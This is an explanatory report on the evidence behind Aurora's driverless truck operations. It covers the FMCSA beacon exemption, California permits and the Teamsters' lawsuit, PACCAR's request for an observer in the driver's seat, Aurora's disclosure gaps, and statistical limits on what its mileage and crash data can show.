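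CDLLife (2026) reported that a small fleet owner, one of 183 people and groups who had commented by late April, wanted "independent, third-party validation" before any exemption. The agency had meanwhile decided to study whether drivers' warning devices improve road safety at all, but it did not wait for the results before granting the exemption, which Garner-Bunch (2026) reported on 8 October in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*.

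The exemption runs until 7 October 2031. According to *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026), the lights must come on within five minutes and companies must report every year. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, objected that the evidence did not cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. FMCSA concluded that Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new conditions, were enough.

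Policy and tighter terms changed the result far more than new evidence did. The episode supports the unions on one point, since outside readers found basic gaps in a study that Aurora had presented as proof of equal safety. It is weaker evidence for government review as a remedy, because FMCSA's judgement of the same two studies changed with its priorities, even though the agency had no shares in Aurora.

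### California and Congress

California had long banned tests of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Its legislature twice passed bills that would in effect have kept driverless trucks off its highways, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. On 28 April 2026 the state lifted the ban on testing, and in August it gave permits to Aurora and its rival Kodiak. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*, describes the permits as narrow because they require a safety driver behind the wheel and bar the trucks from roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless they are on a direct route. For now, Aurora tests in California under roughly the condition the Teamsters wanted in Texas. Popa mentions no state review of a safety case, so it is unclear whether California examined Aurora's before issuing the permit.

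The Teamsters' California branch sued anyway on 5 August, asking a court in Alameda County to strike down the new rules. It argued that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had failed to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks and had not properly weighed the risk to other road users. The court can rule on both arguments without deciding whether Aurora's trucks are safe. The suit was still pending on 18 August, when *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reported on it, and no ruling appears to be public.

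Congress could make such state battles largely irrelevant. Fong reports that the trucking provisions in the stalled BUILD America 250 Act would create a national framework and override state laws, so a state could probably no longer pass a law like House Bill 4402. The framework would compare autonomous trucks with human-driven ones, which would give the Teamsters the benchmark they say is missing but not independent evaluation.

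## What the observer's return and the public data show

PACCAR, which owns the Peterbilt and Kenworth brands, built the trucks that Aurora launched with. Within three weeks of the launch, PACCAR wanted a person in the driver's seat. It has published nothing about this intervention comparable to FMCSA's published reasons for rejecting, and later accepting, Aurora's evidence on warning lights.

### From the back seat to the front

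Aurora started with two trucks. Nobody sat in the front, but on some trips an observer rode in the back. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* explains that the observer rode along when Aurora expected bad weather, which its trucks could not yet drive through. The truck would pull over by itself, and the observer could then switch it to manual driving and finish the trip.

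On 16 May 2025 Aurora moved the observer to the driver's seat. Urmson (2025) wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". He was confident that the change was "not required to operate the truck safely" and cited the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case. Aurora agreed anyway, out of respect for a long-standing partner. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck. Aurora continued to count the miles as driverless.

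The trade press described the change differently. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person in the driver's seat could intervene if needed. An Aurora spokesperson complained that the media were confusing observers with drivers. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025), the spokesperson said that observers do not intervene while the truck is in driverless mode and "could be in any seat".

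Both accounts may be accurate, since one concerns what the observer could do and the other what Aurora wants the observer to do. In Aurora's supervised tests, a pilot can take control at any moment by moving the steering wheel or pressing a pedal. An observer in the same seat can reach the same wheel and pedals. Aurora does not appear to have said whether using them would still take control in driverless mode, or whether it expects an observer who sees a crash coming to sit still.

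### Why PACCAR might have wanted a person there

PACCAR's stated reason is hard to reconcile with Aurora's description of the observer. If the prototype parts were in the steering or brakes and one failed at 65 miles an hour, a person in the driver's seat could help only by taking control, which Aurora says the observer will not do. Either PACCAR expected the person to intervene or it was worried about something other than a mechanical failure. In his statement, Urmson attributes to PACCAR only the wish for a person in the seat, while the description of that person's job comes from Aurora.

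PACCAR may have doubted the evidence. It knows its own prototype parts better than Aurora does, and Aurora's safety case has to rely partly on truck makers for the soundness of the vehicle itself. Two days before the announcement, the short seller Bleecker Street Research had claimed that Aurora lacked PACCAR's permission to commercialise its trucks with autonomous driving, and that PACCAR thought the technology needed more time. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so the firm's claims need independent support. Aurora declined to comment on the report to Insurance Journal. It told Axios that it owned the trucks and had itself validated and approved them for driverless use, which could be true even if PACCAR had not agreed. Aurora's spokesperson said that neither safety concerns nor newly discovered technical problems had prompted the move.

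Liability and reputation would also explain the request. If a truck with an empty cab and experimental PACCAR parts killed somebody, the family would probably sue PACCAR as well as Aurora. Axios noticed that somebody had removed or covered the Peterbilt logo in the launch photographs Aurora supplied, which suggests that one of the companies did not want the brand shown. PACCAR also accepts empty cabs in some places. Peterbilt trucks with a system from Aurora's rival Kodiak run without anyone aboard on private oilfield roads in Texas and New Mexico, according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026). A crash there is less likely to involve the public, though that lowers the danger as well as the legal exposure.

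Urmson later described the request as a matter of appearances. That fits the spokesperson's remark that the observer could sit anywhere, and it would explain why Aurora agreed without conceding anything about safety. But Urmson has an obvious interest in this explanation, and it does not account for the prototype parts that he himself gave as PACCAR's reason, or for how long PACCAR has held its position. On 28 July 2026 PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, told investors, "We have no plans to take the driver out at this point in time."

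Concern about liability and reputation fits the public facts best, partly because it is compatible with some doubt about the parts. A truck maker can object to an unproven component being used on public roads, in a truck bearing its name with nobody in it, without believing the system is unsafe. The evidence is thin, however, because PACCAR declined to comment to Axios and did not answer Insurance Journal. It has never publicly explained which parts it meant, how they might fail, what a person who does not operate the truck would do about it, or whether it had read Aurora's safety case. If PACCAR's engineers had read the case and still wanted somebody in the seat, that would count against Aurora's judgement far more than a request from PACCAR's lawyers would.

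### Trucks that PACCAR did not build

Aurora avoided the disagreement by changing trucks. By October 2025 it was buying International LT tractors so that it could run without a driver in the cab from the second quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). In a later shareholder letter, Aurora promised that the new trucks would operate "without a partner-requested observer". The company announced their launch on 22 July 2026, three weeks after the second quarter ended.

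Roush, an engineering firm, fits the tractors with redundant systems and Aurora's second-generation hardware. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reported that Aurora had closed its safety case before the launch and that nobody sits behind the wheel. A member of the roadside assistance team may ride in the rear seat on some trips. An Aurora spokeswoman said these employees "are not observers", according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). In the first weeks of the service, an employee also rode in the back to help a stopped truck get moving again.

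If PACCAR's prototype parts were the problem, switching to a truck without them is a reasonable answer. But Transport Topics describes Aurora as "going it alone" on the International trucks, so Aurora no longer needs a truck maker's goodwill to run them with no one in the cab, and it appears to face no outside pressure comparable to PACCAR's.

Truck makers will regain some influence if Aurora moves to factory-built vehicles. Aurora is still planning third-generation hardware with PACCAR, for PACCAR's assembly lines, and Volvo intends to begin driverless operation with Aurora's system in the first quarter of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). In 2025 a Volvo spokesperson told Axios that the company would remove its safety driver only after it had "thoroughly evaluated all factors". Both manufacturers have moved more slowly than Aurora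 with the same system. They have larger businesses to protect and less to gain from being first, so their caution is not evidence of a defect.

### What Aurora publishes and what it keeps back

Outsiders could settle much of this if they could see the evidence. Aurora publishes more than the law requires, but most of it describes how the company works rather than its results. The table summarizes the situation in mid-2026, based on the public record.

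| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Safety argument | The general framework of claims | The evidence, and the risks that Aurora's board accepted |
| Testing | Numbers of requirements and tests; the result of replaying 29 fatal crashes | Failure rates; the assumptions behind the replays |
| Safety indicators | The kinds of data Aurora may use, such as braking, reaction times and system faults | The values, and the limits that trigger action |
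| Remote assistance | What the specialists do | Trucks per specialist; how often trucks need help |
| Driving record | Total driverless miles and on-time performance | Miles with and without a person in the driver's seat; any takeovers by observers |
| Collisions | None that Aurora attributes to its system | The rules for attributing a collision |

The 2.7 million tests average about 270 per requirement, but that does not show how thorough they were. A million easy variations of a lane change would reveal less than a few hundred hard cases. Aurora's board can also accept a risk when a requirement fails its test. The total does not show how often that happened, or whether any of the accepted risks involved the parts that worried PACCAR.

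Urmson has declined to say how many trucks each remote assistant handles. The assistants see a truck's sensor feeds and can suggest what it should do, for example at an unusual road closure. They cannot steer it, and Aurora designed the truck to follow a suggestion only when it can do so safely. An overloaded assistant is therefore unlikely to cause a crash directly. The number of trucks per assistant matters more when a storm crosses a busy route and a dozen trucks stop within minutes, because each is a hazard on the shoulder until someone deals with it. It will matter even more with 200 trucks than with the 25 Aurora was running in July 2026.

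In July 2025 Aurora (2025) introduced Aurora Driver Live, a public livestream of its trucks, as part of its "commitment to industry-leading transparency". Few companies let the public watch their product at work, and viewers can see that the trucks drive competently in ordinary traffic. The dangers that worry safety researchers are too rare to catch this way, since even a truck driving at 65 miles an hour, day and night, would cover only about 570,000 miles in a year.

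Aurora has fair reasons for withholding some of this information. Detailed test results could help competitors, and companies define hard braking differently, so a count alone would invite misleading comparisons. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the number of times an observer took over driving.

### The 29 replayed crashes

The most striking safety result in Aurora's 2025 report is its perfect score in a simulation of 29 fatal crashes between Dallas and Houston. Had the 29 been a random sample of such crashes, the score would have implied with 95 per cent confidence that the system could prevent at least 90 per cent of them. But Aurora counted only crashes in which its system could have been driving the vehicle at fault, which makes success much easier. If a driver caused a crash by falling asleep or speeding, software that does neither removes the cause before any difficult decision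 arises. The 29 exclude fatal crashes in which the truck would have had to escape another driver's mistake.

The replays also depend on Aurora's inputs. None of its trucks recorded those crashes, so its engineers had to reconstruct what the sensors would have detected, and police records rarely give every vehicle's exact speed and position. If the software detects a simulated pedestrian perfectly, the replay tests the software's decisions but does not show whether the real sensors would have detected a person in dark clothes at night.

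Replays of human crashes also cannot show how many new crashes the software might cause. If the software prevented all 29 crashes but caused 30 others in the same traffic, the road would be slightly more dangerous than before. Aurora has published no comparable score for how often its system creates a danger that a human driver would not have created.

### What 440,000 miles can show

Driving on real roads can expose the software's mistakes too, and Aurora's driverless mileage has grown quickly. The trucks had covered just over 6,000 miles when the observer moved forward and 20,000 by the end of June 2025 (*Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2025), all in daylight and clear weather. They passed 100,000 miles that October (*Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2025) and 250,000 in January 2026 (*Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, 2026). Aurora (2026) told investors that the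 total was nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June 2026, with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions".

If none of those 440,000 miles included a fatal crash, dividing 3 by the mileage, as in the earlier calculation, gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 680 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That is about 450 times the rate for human-driven heavy trucks, using a round, illustrative figure of 1.5 per 100 million miles. Aurora's record would therefore rule out only rates above that bound. A fleet with 100 times the human rate would still have a 52 per cent chance of driving the same distance without a fatal crash.

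Aurora would need about 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show by mileage alone that its rate was no higher than 1.5. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 316 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash.

If Aurora's planned 200 trucks each drove 150,000 miles a year, they would take nearly seven years to cover the distance. A fleet of 3,000 could do it in less than six months, but the public would be sharing the road with those trucks before anyone had shown statistically that they were safe. These figures support Aurora's argument that it cannot wait for the mileage before launching.

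The 440,000 miles are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of them seem to date from the period when an observer sat in the driver's seat of the PACCAR trucks. This makes no difference if observers never touched the controls, but only Aurora knows whether they did. The trucks also drove mainly on highways and set out in good conditions. Human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile in those circumstances than on all roads together, so a fair comparison would use a lower human rate and need more miles.

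Aurora argued in 2021 that any change to hardware or software would reset the count of miles to zero. By that standard, the count restarted in July 2026 for its second-generation trucks, which have a new chassis, computer and sensors. The standard is too strict, because much of what the company learned must carry over. But Aurora cannot use it to dismiss mileage as proof and then cite the accumulated total to reassure people about a different truck.

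### Crash reports and milder collisions

Aurora decides what counts as "Aurora Driver-attributed", so that label also needs checking. A truck that brakes hard for no good reason and gets hit from behind may not be at fault under traffic law and still have caused the crash. Human crash rates usually include collisions in which the truck driver did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to count all of Aurora's collisions too.

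Federal data offer a partial check. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes if their automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Regardless of fault, they must report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist being hit, an air bag going off, a tow, or property damage above a threshold. The agency publishes the reports by company, with the month, the type of road and what the vehicle hit, so a reader can look for collisions that Aurora's phrase would exclude.

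Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so anyone who wants a crash rate must divide the government's crash count by Aurora's own mileage figure. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the system version, the crash narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. A crash outside that domain would mean that Aurora's restrictions on where and when its trucks drive had failed. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects to the redaction of narratives, which researchers need to work out how a crash happened.

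Few of the crashes in the federal record so far involve trucks. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted 1,493 reported crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025, of which 37 involved heavy vehicles. Those 37 are the total for all companies, and without mileage they do not show whether trucks did better or worse than robotaxis.

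Milder crashes are more common, so they can show much sooner whether the trucks are safer than human drivers. Suppose human-driven trucks on the same roads have a reportable crash every 500,000 miles, a figure chosen only for illustration. A fleet exactly as safe would have had a 41 per cent chance of no reportable crashes in 440,000 miles, so a clean record to June 2026 would still prove little. But 200 trucks driving a combined 30 million miles a year would have about 60 such crashes at the human rate. If they had 40 in a year, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

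Near misses happen even more often. If the trucks braked hard once every 1,000 miles, Aurora would already have had about 440 cases by June 2026, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 per cent and to see whether a software update had changed it. Aurora collects such data for its safety indicators.

Neither measure can substitute for data on fatal crashes. A system with quick reactions and long-range sensors may have far fewer minor crashes than a human driver and still fail to recognise a person lying in its lane. A low rate of minor crashes would be good evidence that the trucks handle everyday traffic well, but the rare failures that kill people may have different causes.
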